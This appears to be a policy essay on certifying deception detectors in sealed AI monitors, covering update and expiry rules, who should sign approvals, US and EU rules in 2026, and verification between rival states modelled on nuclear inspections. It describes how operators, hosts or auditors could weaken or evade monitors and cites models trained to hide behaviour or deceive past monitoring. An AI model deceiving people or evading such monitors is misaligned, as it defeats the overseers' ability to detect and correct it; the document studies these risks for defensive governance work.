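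The operator may also control the clock, and could set it back so that the monitor accepts an expired list. The Update Framework leaves open how to handle wrong clocks. The monitor could instead get the date from a regulator, in a signed message that includes a random number the monitor has just chosen.

TUF delivers files but doesn't uninstall them, so taking a package off the approved list leaves the running copies in place. The monitor also needs a rule to check the list regularly and stop using any package no longer on it. If the timestamp lasts one day, an operator who blocks all updates can keep a withdrawn detector in service for at most another day. A week-long timestamp gives the operator up to a week, but prevents a one-day failure at the signing service from making every monitor's approval lapse.

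### When no valid detector is loaded

The specification leaves the response to a failed update up to each application. The simplest rule for a sealed monitor is to stop the model, though a missed renewal could then cause an outage for millions of users. Letting the model run unmonitored would avoid the outage but give an operator a reason to let approvals lapse.

The best response probably depends on why there is no valid detector:

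| Situation | How well the old detector works | A response short of stopping the model |
|---|---|---|
| The approval has expired, but the model is the same | About as well as before, unless someone has learned to evade it | Keep the detector running for a short grace period and report the lapse |
| The approvers have withdrawn the detector over a blind spot | As before, except in the known gap | Keep it running, and have a second system read the text of the affected requests |
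| The model has changed and its new detector isn't ready | Unknown, with a large drop in roughly half of Duan's fine-tuning tests | Go back to the previous model, whose detector is still valid |

Whatever the rule for outages, the approvers should sign it in advance as part of the monitor's software. Otherwise the operator will choose the response during an outage, when the pressure to switch off monitoring is greatest.

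The hardware also needs a way to enforce the rule. One option is to keep the model's weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine whose attestation shows a valid detector. An operator with an unencrypted copy of the weights could still run the model on an unmonitored machine.

### Changes approved in advance

A full review of every update could take longer than the model stays in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI, whose makers want to keep improving them after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can have future changes approved together with the device. The plan has three parts:

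- a description of each planned change
- the method for developing, testing and releasing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

Under a law from December 2022, a device maker doesn't need a new application for a change that follows an approved plan. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the method for making changes must cover test data kept apart from the training data, events that trigger retraining, pass marks, and checks that nothing else about the device gets worse. The maker must also say when it would go back to the earlier version. Changes have to stay within the device's intended use.

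A detector plan could work in much the same way. It could require the auditor to refit the probe after any fine-tuning, using corpus version 7 and the same layers and training settings. The new version would pass if it missed no more than 12 of 200 cases for each behaviour, and approvers could then sign the update within days. A new definition of deception or a different type of probe would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

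The comparison has limits. A company that sells a tumour detector loses customers if the device stops finding tumours, whereas an AI developer may prefer a detector that raises fewer alarms. Someone else should therefore run the acceptance test, or the developer should run it only inside attested hardware. Fine-tuning the monitored model also changes what the detector measures, so a fine-tuned model is more like a new kind of patient than a new version of the device.

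Small losses can also add up under a plan. If each update may lower recall by two percentage points, a detector that starts at 95% can fall to 85% after five updates that all follow the rules. The FDA guards against a similar problem when a maker seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. The maker must compare the new device with the existing one as originally cleared, before any changes under its plan. A certifier could likewise compare every detector update with both the first approved version and the latest one.

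### Emergency updates

Suppose someone publishes a way of phrasing dangerous requests that the detector misses. A full review of a new version takes 30 days, during which the gap lets through 20 requests a day, or 600 in all. A rushed version could close the gap at once, but if it fails and nobody notices for ten days, it could also miss the 100 requests a day that the old version was catching, which adds another 1,000.

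Let q be the chance that the rushed version doesn't work. Rushing then lets through fewer dangerous requests on average when

600(1 − q) > 1,000q

which means q below 37.5%. If the new phrasing accounts for only five requests a day, the limit falls to 13%. All these numbers are invented, and there are no published figures on how often rushed detectors fail compared with fully reviewed ones. Without them, neither approach has a general claim to be better.

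If the emergency detector runs alongside the old one and an alarm from either counts, the old detector still catches whatever it caught before. A faulty addition then can't create new misses unless its false alarms overwhelm the reviewers, but it might flag lawful conversations that nobody thought to test. Approvers could limit both problems by having emergency approvals expire after two weeks unless a full review has confirmed them.

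The developer can't rely on the old detector when the emergency is a new model, because the detector may no longer work on it. The developer can usually keep serving the previous model until the review is finished. Waiting is harder to justify if the new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the previous one, because users are exposed to that flaw during the review.

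## Developers, auditors and safety institutes as certifiers

Someone has to sign every approval, update and withdrawal of a detector, and within one country the likely signers are the developer, an outside auditor and a government safety institute. None of them certifies detectors yet, and the laws and agreements in force in December 2026 don't require them to. The developer knows the model best but has business reasons to prefer a detector that rarely raises alarms. The auditor often depends on the developer for access or pay, and the institute depends on politicians for its staff and powers.

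### Declarations, certificates and accreditation

Other industries already have terms for these roles. *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO/IEC, classifies checks by who carries them out.

| Who checks | Name of the resulting statement | Example with a detector |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier (first party) | Declaration | A developer states that its own detector meets a requirement |
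| A customer, or someone representing users (second party) | No special term | A bank tests the detector before buying access to the model |
| An independent body with no interest as a user (third party) | Certification | An auditor tests the detector and states that it meets the requirement |
| An authority that checks the certifiers | Accreditation | A government body finds an auditor competent and impartial |

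A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, sets requirements for the bodies that certify products.

Under these definitions, a consultant that a developer hires and controls counts as the first party. Goodfire's work at OpenAI might be first-party too, since its main audience is OpenAI's staff. The standard lists regulators as an example of the second party because they represent the public. An institute that approves detectors as a regulator is therefore not certifying them in the strict sense, though it could still be accountable for the approval.

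ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. An auditor that no developer controls may still lack impartiality because it wants a developer to renew its contract.

The word "attestation" could cause confusion because the standard uses it for any statement that a product meets its requirements, including the supplier's own. A developer could advertise an "attested detector" when it had only written a declaration, and a customer might think that a chip had signed something.

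### The three candidates compared

| | Developer | Auditor | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to activations | Complete | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the law or the developer allows |
| Skill | Knows the model best | Often specialised, but few such organisations exist | Some strong researchers, but limited staff |
| Money and incentives | Loses customers through false alarms | Often needs the developer's fees or goodwill | Public budget that politicians set |
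| Liability | Courts and regulators can pursue it over harm | May lose its reputation, or a licence if the law requires one | Usually hard to sue |
| Power to refuse | Can hold back its own model | Can refuse to sign, but can't stop a release | Depends on the law |
| Speed | Hours or days | Weeks, if the developer allows it | Weeks or months |

#### The developer

The best reason to let developers certify detectors is that they can already carry out every step. They have the activations, plenty of harmless traffic for testing, and engineers who know what changed in the last update. When someone publishes a way around a detector, the developer can train a new version the same day, while an outsider may still be negotiating access.

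The developer also has a lot to lose if its model causes harm. It could lose more under the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

A developer's declaration may be good enough when an outsider can easily check it. For example, recorded tasks show whether an agent needed a tool, so an auditor with access to the model can compare a probe's predictions with those answers and quickly repeat the developer's count.

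A developer that certified its own deception detector would also settle disputes about whether it had labelled the test cases correctly. Suppose the detector catches 180 of 200 lies, a recall of 90%. If the developer decides that ten of the 20 misses were honest mistakes by the model, recall rises to 180 out of 190, or about 95%, with no change to the detector. The ten cases may really be doubtful, and the developer may be sincere, but it benefits from the higher figure.

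Insiders also miss weaknesses in their own monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

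#### The auditor

An auditor doesn't sell the model, so it loses nothing directly if a detector fails the test. It can also work with several developers and recognise a problem it has seen before. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, wants a competitive market of such organisations. In its statement on a US bill, Fathom argues that AI capabilities are growing faster than people's ability to keep them in check.

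The evidence on how auditors work today is less encouraging. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

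Four days might be enough to run an existing challenge set through a detector, but would rarely be enough to collect a new model's replies, agree on which are lies and test a deception detector on them. An auditor short of time will be tempted to reuse the previous model's replies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting group, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". Refusing their money only partly solves this problem. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Accenture, which Anthropic chose for embedded evaluation, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies.

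METR and SecureBio published these facts themselves, so readers can consider them when judging the results. A ban on all such ties would leave very few auditors. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, expects people with the right expertise to have had some contact with the companies.

An auditor also can't force anyone to act on a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up. A sealed monitor could be one such tool if it loaded only detectors the auditor had signed.

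#### The safety institute

A government institute doesn't depend on developers for business, and the law can give it access that no auditor could negotiate. It may also have skilled staff. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, produced some of the most careful recent work on lie detectors, including the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide their behaviour.

There are few enough companies for one institute to handle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers in the United States. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch. If each of the five released four models a year, and each model had one detector that took 20 business days to test, the work would take 400 business days, less than two teams could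 do in a year. The real load would be heavier, because each model may need several detectors and companies often release models at about the same time.

Funding for certification may be available. A draft House bill from June 2026 would give CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That money would have to cover all of CAISI's work, and Congress has not passed the bill.

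Staff shortages would matter most if the law set a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposal that requires CAISI to evaluate models before release but doesn't let it block them. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the requirement works only if CAISI can keep up. The same rule for detectors would let a placeholder detector go into service untested if the certifier ran out of time.

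Institutes are also exposed to political pressure. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025, and CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute later that year. The new names don't show that testing got worse, but ministers can change an institute's priorities just as easily. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Officials who answer to him could find it hard to insist on a detector for models that plot against their operators.

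A government might also want detectors for things it should not monitor. If the same institute writes the definitions, approves the detectors and receives the alarms, nobody outside government can stop it from adding a detector for political protest.

### The access that a claim requires

An outsider, whether private or public, can certify only what its access lets it check. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents on this point. It ranks access in five levels, from sending prompts and reading the answers to having evaluators embedded by the state. It calls the difference between the access a claim requires and the access evaluators normally get the "audit gap".

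The gap is widest for claims that something is absent. Tests of a model's answers can show that it can write a computer virus, but they can't show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides an objective during the test gives the same answers as one without it. Seth and Sankarapu rate California's SB-53, a law on catastrophic AI risks, among the worst cases, because checking the claims it covers requires access that evaluators don't yet have on any scale. They say their ratings are partly a matter of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text.

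Access has improved since evaluators signed the 2024–2025 agreements behind those ratings. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that working on the developer's premises was the best arrangement but not yet feasible. OpenAI now hosts outside assessors, so the remaining obstacles there are more contractual than technical. For a probe, the auditor needs at least what Tlaie and Farrell call grey-box access, a middle level that includes activations.

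Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which evaluators would check evidence from inside a model:

1. The developer makes a claim that an outsider can test on its own cases, such as that the model refuses detailed help with biological weapons.
2. It supplies three kinds of evidence. One is a linear probe for the behaviour. Another is an experiment that disables parts of the model and measures how much less often it refuses. The last is a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training.
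3. The evaluator or another independent body sets minimum results in advance. The developer and evaluator can agree on stricter ones but not weaker ones.
4. The evaluator repeats the work inside a TEE on a fixed computing budget, such as one day on an H100.
5. It publishes the outcome even if the check fails.

Keeping the minimum out of the contract is a good idea because it stops an auditor that needs the work from bargaining the minimum away. The proposed minimum for the probe, an AUROC of 0.95, is less convincing, because a detector can have a high AUROC yet miss every harmful case at the threshold it has to use. The figure also draws on results that Goldowsky-Dill's team published for its deception probe, and later teams measured lower recall when they rebuilt that probe. A minimum recall at a fixed false-positive rate would suit a detector better.

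The evaluator would also run the developer's own code, so a flawed method could give the same flawed result twice. Seth and Sankarapu expect the probe to be practical on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They think that disabling parts of the largest models inside a TEE is not yet feasible, and neither is the comparison across training stages.

### What the rules say in December 2026

The closest thing to a current US requirement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The president and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed it on 29 September. It creates no new legal duties, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

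CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no single test method.

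The Accord comes closest to covering detectors where it describes the auditor's job. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, under which the auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Detection would ordinarily include a probe, but the company decides what the probe is intended to do. If the company wants it to almost never interrupt customers, a probe with a threshold of 0.99 could be operating as intended. An auditor hired under the Accord should therefore ask for each detector's stated purpose, threshold and error counts.

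The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, restrict a model's sale and fine the provider. "Other technical means" seems broad enough to include access to activations, but the Act doesn't mention activations or require internal detectors. According to NPR, the Act recommends but does not require that large developers use outside evaluators.

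#### The US bills

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals for the most advanced models, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues compared them in early December.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
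| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and a company could release several new models in that time. The comparison doesn't mention internal detectors in any of the three, though a short summary could easily omit them.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, could cover detectors without naming them. It would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. Its provisions on licensing, access and reports don't mention activations or probes, but they give the verifier access to systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for its work. A verifier could argue that this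 includes activations, but a developer could dispute that.

To get a licence, the verifier must submit a plan listing the technologies, measurements and methods it will use. The verifier could include internal detectors in that plan, and the licensing official could make good detectors a condition of the licence. Detectors could then become part of federal oversight without Congress voting on them. The bill also counts a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's monitoring as a critical safety incident if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The bill therefore covers the behaviour that deception detectors are built to find, though it does not cover the detectors themselves.

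Verifiers must report at least every six months, describe any important limits on their access, and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to search thoroughly for faults, but also to list every conceivable weakness to protect their licences.

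For a separate yearly audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. A developer could still decline to rehire a strict auditor.

Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's original sponsors, has since revised it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the new version would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do.

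Developers are trying to influence what Congress passes. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory outside reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. This is one journalist's reading of a leaked draft, but it shows why developers shouldn't write the definitions their own detectors have to meet.

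### Dividing the powers

One natural way to divide the work is by what each body does best. The safety institute defines the property to be detected and approves the corpus, the developer fits the detector's weights, and the auditor tests the result. The detector goes onto the approved list once two of the three have signed. No single body can approve or block a detector, but any two can overrule the third.

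| Who signs | What they could approve over the other's objection |
|---|---|
| Developer and auditor | A detector trained on a narrower definition than the institute's |
| Developer and institute | A detector that failed the auditor's test, because both want a quick release |
| Auditor and institute | A detector that the developer knows will block thousands of ordinary customers |

The developer and auditor are probably the pair most likely to cause trouble, because the developer chose the auditor and may hire it again. If those two can approve a detector without the institute, they don't have to follow the institute's definition.

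A two-of-three vote also treats the signatures as interchangeable, but each one certifies a different fact. The institute confirms that the trainer used the approved corpus, the developer confirms that the weights fit the model that customers use, and the auditor confirms that the detector caught, say, 188 of 200 cases. If the auditor hasn't signed, nobody has certified how many cases the detector catches. Voting makes more sense when several bodies have checked the same thing, such as three auditors that ran separate tests.

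Requiring all three signatures solves this but lets any one signatory block a detector. A developer might try to keep an old detector by refusing to sign a stricter version. An expiry date on the old approval would discourage this, because the developer's own model would soon have no valid detector. Delay would hurt the institute much less, so it would need a deadline. If the institute missed the deadline, the check should pass to another public body, and the missed deadline should not count as approval.

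#### Who picks the auditor

Even a rule that requires the auditor's signature can fail if the developer can keep looking for a lenient one. Suppose a country has six licensed auditors, and each has an 80% chance of rejecting a particular bad detector, independently of the others. If the institute assigns one at random, the bad detector has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all six and submit only the best result, the chance is

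1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

These figures are invented, and real auditors' mistakes would partly overlap, which would lower the 74%. Two rules would prevent most of the damage. The institute would assign the auditor, and auditors would have to report every test they began, including any the developer cancelled. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no auditor depended on pleasing a particular client, but they would still control auditors' access unless the law guaranteed it.

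#### Government testing or a market of auditors

Under a scheme closer to the SAFE AI Act, the institute would define the property, run the tests and decide whether the model could be released. This would stop developers from shopping for auditors and make it clear who is responsible. But a mistake at the institute would affect every developer's detectors, and a government that wanted weaker tests or political detectors would need to pressure only one body. Letting outside auditors repeat some of the tests and publish the results would make weakened tests or political detectors harder to hide.

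In a market system, by contrast, the institute would only accredit auditors, and each auditor would set its own definitions, run its own tests and issue its own certificates. Tlaie and Farrell favour accreditation by national authorities, and accrediting auditors takes far fewer public staff than testing every model. However, a developer could choose the auditor with the narrowest definition. One auditor might count only false statements as deception, while another also counted misleading true ones. Both would issue a "deception" certificate, and customers could not easily tell which definition it used.

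#### A workable combination

The most defensible arrangement for a single country probably has these parts:

- The institute publishes the definition, the approved corpus and the minimum recall, and assigns an accredited auditor.
- The developer fits the weights under the auditor's supervision and signs a statement identifying the model.
- The auditor tests the finished detector on its own cases and signs the results.
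- The institute approves the detector only if it has both of those signatures, and gives published reasons if it refuses.
- Either the auditor or the institute can suspend the approval, but an appeals body must quickly confirm the suspension.
- A group from outside government and industry can read the definition and corpus, and can object if they cover lawful political activity.

This arrangement can fail even when everyone does the job honestly. Suppose the institute defines deception as stating something the model believes to be false. The developer fits a good probe to that definition, the auditor confirms that it catches 190 of 200 such statements, and all three sign an accurate certificate. The model then misleads a customer with carefully chosen true facts, and the monitor doesn't flag it.

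Afterwards, the developer could blame the definition, the institute could blame the auditor for not noticing the gap, and the auditor could reply that nobody had asked it to test true but misleading statements. ISO/IEC uses the term "scheme owner" for the organisation responsible for developing and maintaining a certification programme's rules. Here that would be the institute, so it would have to revise the definition and decide whether existing approvals could stand in the meantime.

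## Certifying detectors between rival states

A court or regulator can make a developer in its own country admit an auditor, but nobody has that power over two rival states. Suppose one of them agrees to run a deception detector on its most advanced models, and the other wants to check that it does. The inspected state, or host, owns the building and may have influence over the company that makes the chips. The inspecting state will worry that the host has rigged the monitor not to report deception, while the host will worry that a foreign detector is a means of stealing its secrets.

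Arms-control specialists distinguish certification, in which the host checks that a device reveals only what the two sides agreed, from authentication, in which the inspector checks that the device measures what it is supposed to measure. Certification in this sense is much narrower than the ISO/IEC kind. A box that always shows a green light would pass certification easily because it leaks nothing, and so would a placeholder detector.

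### A box that answers yes or no

In 2007, Britain and Norway began to study how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country was dismantling a warhead. The inspectors can't examine the warhead freely, because that would breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could expose the host's military secrets. The two countries therefore built an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed answer. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes how theirs checks for weapons-grade plutonium:

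1. A sensor outside the container records the gamma rays coming from inside.
2. A small computer uses them to estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240.
3. It compares the ratio with a threshold that both sides have agreed.
4. It reports pass or fail, and the measurements stay inside the box.

If the threshold were 10 to 1, plutonium at 12 to 1 and at 20 to 1 would both pass, and the inspectors would not learn which they had measured. A detector in a sealed monitor has much the same structure, but it measures activations instead of gamma rays and outputs an alarm instead of a pass.

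The two countries designed the box together from ordinary commercial parts. They wrote its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is closer to the chip's own instructions, to see which version was easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tried the box on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. After improving the analysis, they tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples, which helped them estimate its error rates in the laboratory. In 2015 they still called it a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

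Even yes-or-no answers can reveal sensitive information when there are enough of them. NORSAR's *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), a report from one of the Norwegian laboratories involved, warns hosts that harmless pieces of information may become sensitive in combination. Warhead inspectors need a handful of answers, while a monitor on a service with one million requests a day produces a million answers a day. Those answers can carry up to 125 kilobytes, enough for about 20,000 words of English.

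The host could insist on one yes-or-no answer a day about whether the total number of alarms had passed an agreed limit. That would reveal at most 365 bits a year, but it would hide a lot of misbehaviour. The detector with 90% recall in the earlier example raised about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the two sides set the limit at 10,500 to allow for random variation, the model could deceive people roughly 560 times a day before the answer changed.

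### Proving that the reference is genuine

Britain and Norway tried out the whole inspection process in 2008 and 2009. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state that had promised to dismantle a bomb, and Britain played the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the information barrier four times and got the expected answer each time.

NORSAR reports that none of this could show that the object was the bomb Torland had declared. The inspectors also had serial numbers and a partial history of the weapon, but Torland had supplied both. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. Measuring one reference warhead and comparing the others with it doesn't solve it, because a host that presents a fake as the reference can pass off any number of matching fakes.

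One part of this problem is easier for AI, because an inspector can compare hashes to check that the model used to fit a detector is the one the host declared. Finding genuine examples of the behaviour is harder. Laboratories can share standard samples of plutonium, which has the same physical properties in every country, but nobody has standard samples of deception. If the host supplies the test cases, it can choose lies that its detector catches. If the inspector supplies them, the host can reply that its model was only playing a role.

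The exercise also skipped the steps that matter most here, since the players only pretended to certify and authenticate the devices. Torland supplied the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Both teams still finished with high confidence, despite what NORSAR calls obvious weaknesses. Norway and the United Kingdom later warned that people who get on well can mistake their trust in each other for confidence in the process. When the two countries repeated part of the exercise in 2010 with a more guarded host, the inspectors finished with little confidence. They knew too little about the room where the radiation sensor would stand to rule out a faked measurement. An inspector who can't trace the path from the AI model to the monitor couldn't rule one out either.

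### One to use and one to take apart

An inspector who dismantles a device to test it can't then use it. The 2010 exercise dealt with this by random selection for the seals on a container, but not for the information barrier. The host offered a batch of seals, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set away and destroyed it in testing. The host's staff carried the other to the container in a clear plastic bag, so that the inspectors could watch it, and then attached it.

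The same method could work for sealed monitors. Suppose the host delivers ten, and the inspector picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has altered two or more, the inspector will open at least one of them. If it has altered only one, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will pick that one to use and so never open it.

A data centre would need many monitors. If the host has altered 100 out of 1,000, dismantling 29 at random gives the inspector about a 95% chance of opening at least one altered monitor. If the host has altered only one, the chance is 2.9%. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly say in *Verification for International AI Governance* that random inspection can work well against a cheat that requires changing many chips, but not against one that needs a single chip.

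The chosen devices also have to stay in view until they are used. In 2010 both sides lost sight of the seals at times between choosing and using them, which would have given a dishonest host a chance to swap them. The detector file doesn't need to be watched, because its hash would reveal a swap.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| Step in a warhead inspection | Nearest step for a detector | Where the match fails |
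|---|---|---|
| Design the box together | Agree on the program that loads probes and counts alarms | The activations come from a far more complex chip |
| Certify that only the agreed answer gets out | Limit what leaves the monitor | The monitor judges millions of requests, not a few containers |
| Authenticate the box on standard plutonium | Run the detector on a challenge set | The two sides may disagree about which cases are deceptive |
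| Confirm that the object is the declared warhead | Compare the model's hash | The host can run a different model on another machine |
| Dismantle some devices chosen at random | Do the same with monitors | Dismantling may not reveal a change inside an advanced chip |

The most serious mismatch is that models change much more often than warheads. A warhead's plutonium changes very little in a decade, and one threshold can work for many warheads, but a probe can stop working after a single round of fine-tuning. Britain and Norway had worked on their box for about eight years when they published their 2015 account, while an AI company may release several models in one year.

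Much of the host's certification could survive a change of model. If the monitor's program treats the weights purely as numbers to multiply, and always sends out one answer a day, no set of weights can make it send more, so the host can check the program once. The inspector has to repeat authentication for every model. Each release therefore brings the inspector urgent work, while the host has little reason to hurry.

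### Who may load a detector

Two rival states could choose among three loading rules, which give a reluctant party different ways to obstruct.

| Loading rule | What a reluctant host can block | What a reluctant inspector can block |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides approve every detector | Any detector | Any detector |
| Each side adds its own after a leak check | Any foreign detector that it can describe as a leak | Only its own contribution |
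| A treaty body holds the list | Nothing by itself under majority voting, anything under consensus | The same |

Joint approval gives each side a veto, and who gains from it depends on what happens to a new model with no approved detector. If the model has to wait, the inspector can hold back the host's AI industry by refusing approval. If the model can run unmonitored, the host can escape monitoring by refusing. A monitor that shuts a model down when its approval lapses is both a verification tool and an enforcement tool. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) urge caution about combining the two in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

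Joint approval also probably lets the host study every detector, which makes evasion easier. Letting each side add its own detectors avoids this, and as long as an alarm from any detector counts, an added one can't suppress the others' alarms. But the host has good reason to distrust a detector it can't read. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test that reveals whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. Similarly, a foreign probe labelled "deception" could actually detect conversations about submarines, and the host couldn't tell by looking at its weights.

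The host could run the probe on its own texts to see what triggers it, but this would also teach the host how to avoid triggering it. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to go back and forth, each proposing checks that the other finds too revealing, and they don't know where this would end. They suggest, among other things, using assessors from neutral states, or having the side that supplies a secret test commit to its contents before learning how others will check it. If the supplier then has to refuse an obviously harmless check, it looks guilty. Each such check works only once, because afterwards the supplier can prepare for it.

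The two sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as a leak. Otherwise the host could reject every foreign detector on security grounds, which would in effect give it a veto that the inspector lacked.

A treaty body could keep the weights from both rivals and apply one definition to everyone. If it decided by majority vote, neither rival could block a detector alone, but a major power may be unwilling to let other countries vote on what runs inside its most sensitive buildings. If it required consensus, any member could veto a detector. The body would also be an attractive target for spies, since one theft could expose the detectors used in every member state.

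Whichever rule the states choose, the host can still delay certification, because it controls the activations needed to fit each new detector. The agreement could bar the host from deploying a model until its detector has passed, but then the inspector could delay deployment by testing slowly. Deadlines for both sides would limit these delays, and the old model and its detector would stay in service until the new detector passed.

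Combining shared and secret detectors seems most promising for two states that distrust each other but both want the agreement to last. They would agree on a short list of detectors that neither could remove alone. Each could then add a few secret ones, with very little information allowed out. The shared list would guarantee some monitoring, and the secret detectors would make it riskier to train a model to evade the shared ones.

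### Chips that neither side can check

All these rules assume that the monitor's hardware does what both sides think it does. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs to monitor AI agreements. Attestations could be forged. Outsiders also have little way of checking how a chipmaker designs and makes its chips, and letting an auditor into the factory only helps those who trust the auditor.

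Inspecting the finished chip doesn't solve the problem either. Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so dismantling one reveals little about another. Even destructive inspection may miss some changes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering its dopants, the traces of other elements that control how its transistors behave. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

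The nuclear precedent is discouraging here too. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, writes that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Gloria Z thinks more openness could gradually reduce the problem. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their chip designs, and some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Factories are still opaque, but a published design at least gives inspectors something to compare a chip with. She also suggests requiring keys from several parties, so that no single chipmaker could forge an attestation. That would help most if the parties were in different countries.

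Another reply is to use chips simple enough to inspect. Harack and colleagues note that people can reliably image older, single-layer chips, though these are much slower. For one million requests a day of 1,000 tokens each, a linear probe with 4,096 weights needs about 47 million multiplications a second, which is modest even for a fairly simple chip. An inspectable chip could therefore compute the scores, but the activations would still come from an advanced chip that nobody can fully check and that could send false ones.

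### Designs that need less trust

FlexHEG, a proposed extra processor in a tamper-proof casing, would let states rely on simpler hardware around the AI chip instead of having to trust the chip itself. According to Harack and colleagues, a fast chip that nobody can inspect could then do the heavy computation while trusted hardware checks what goes in and out. When a large model runs on several chips, activations pass between them, so the processor might be able to read the ones a probe needs. The design assumes that both states can vet the processor and that its casing will resist a government with months to attack it. Harack and colleagues doubt that any hardware control is safe from a major power with unrestricted physical access.

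Cankaya goes further and tries to avoid any digital chip that both sides have to trust. The design, from 2026, works like this:

1. Network taps record hashes of the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Both sides receive the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
2. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the host must bring the matching data to an isolated audit room in its own building.
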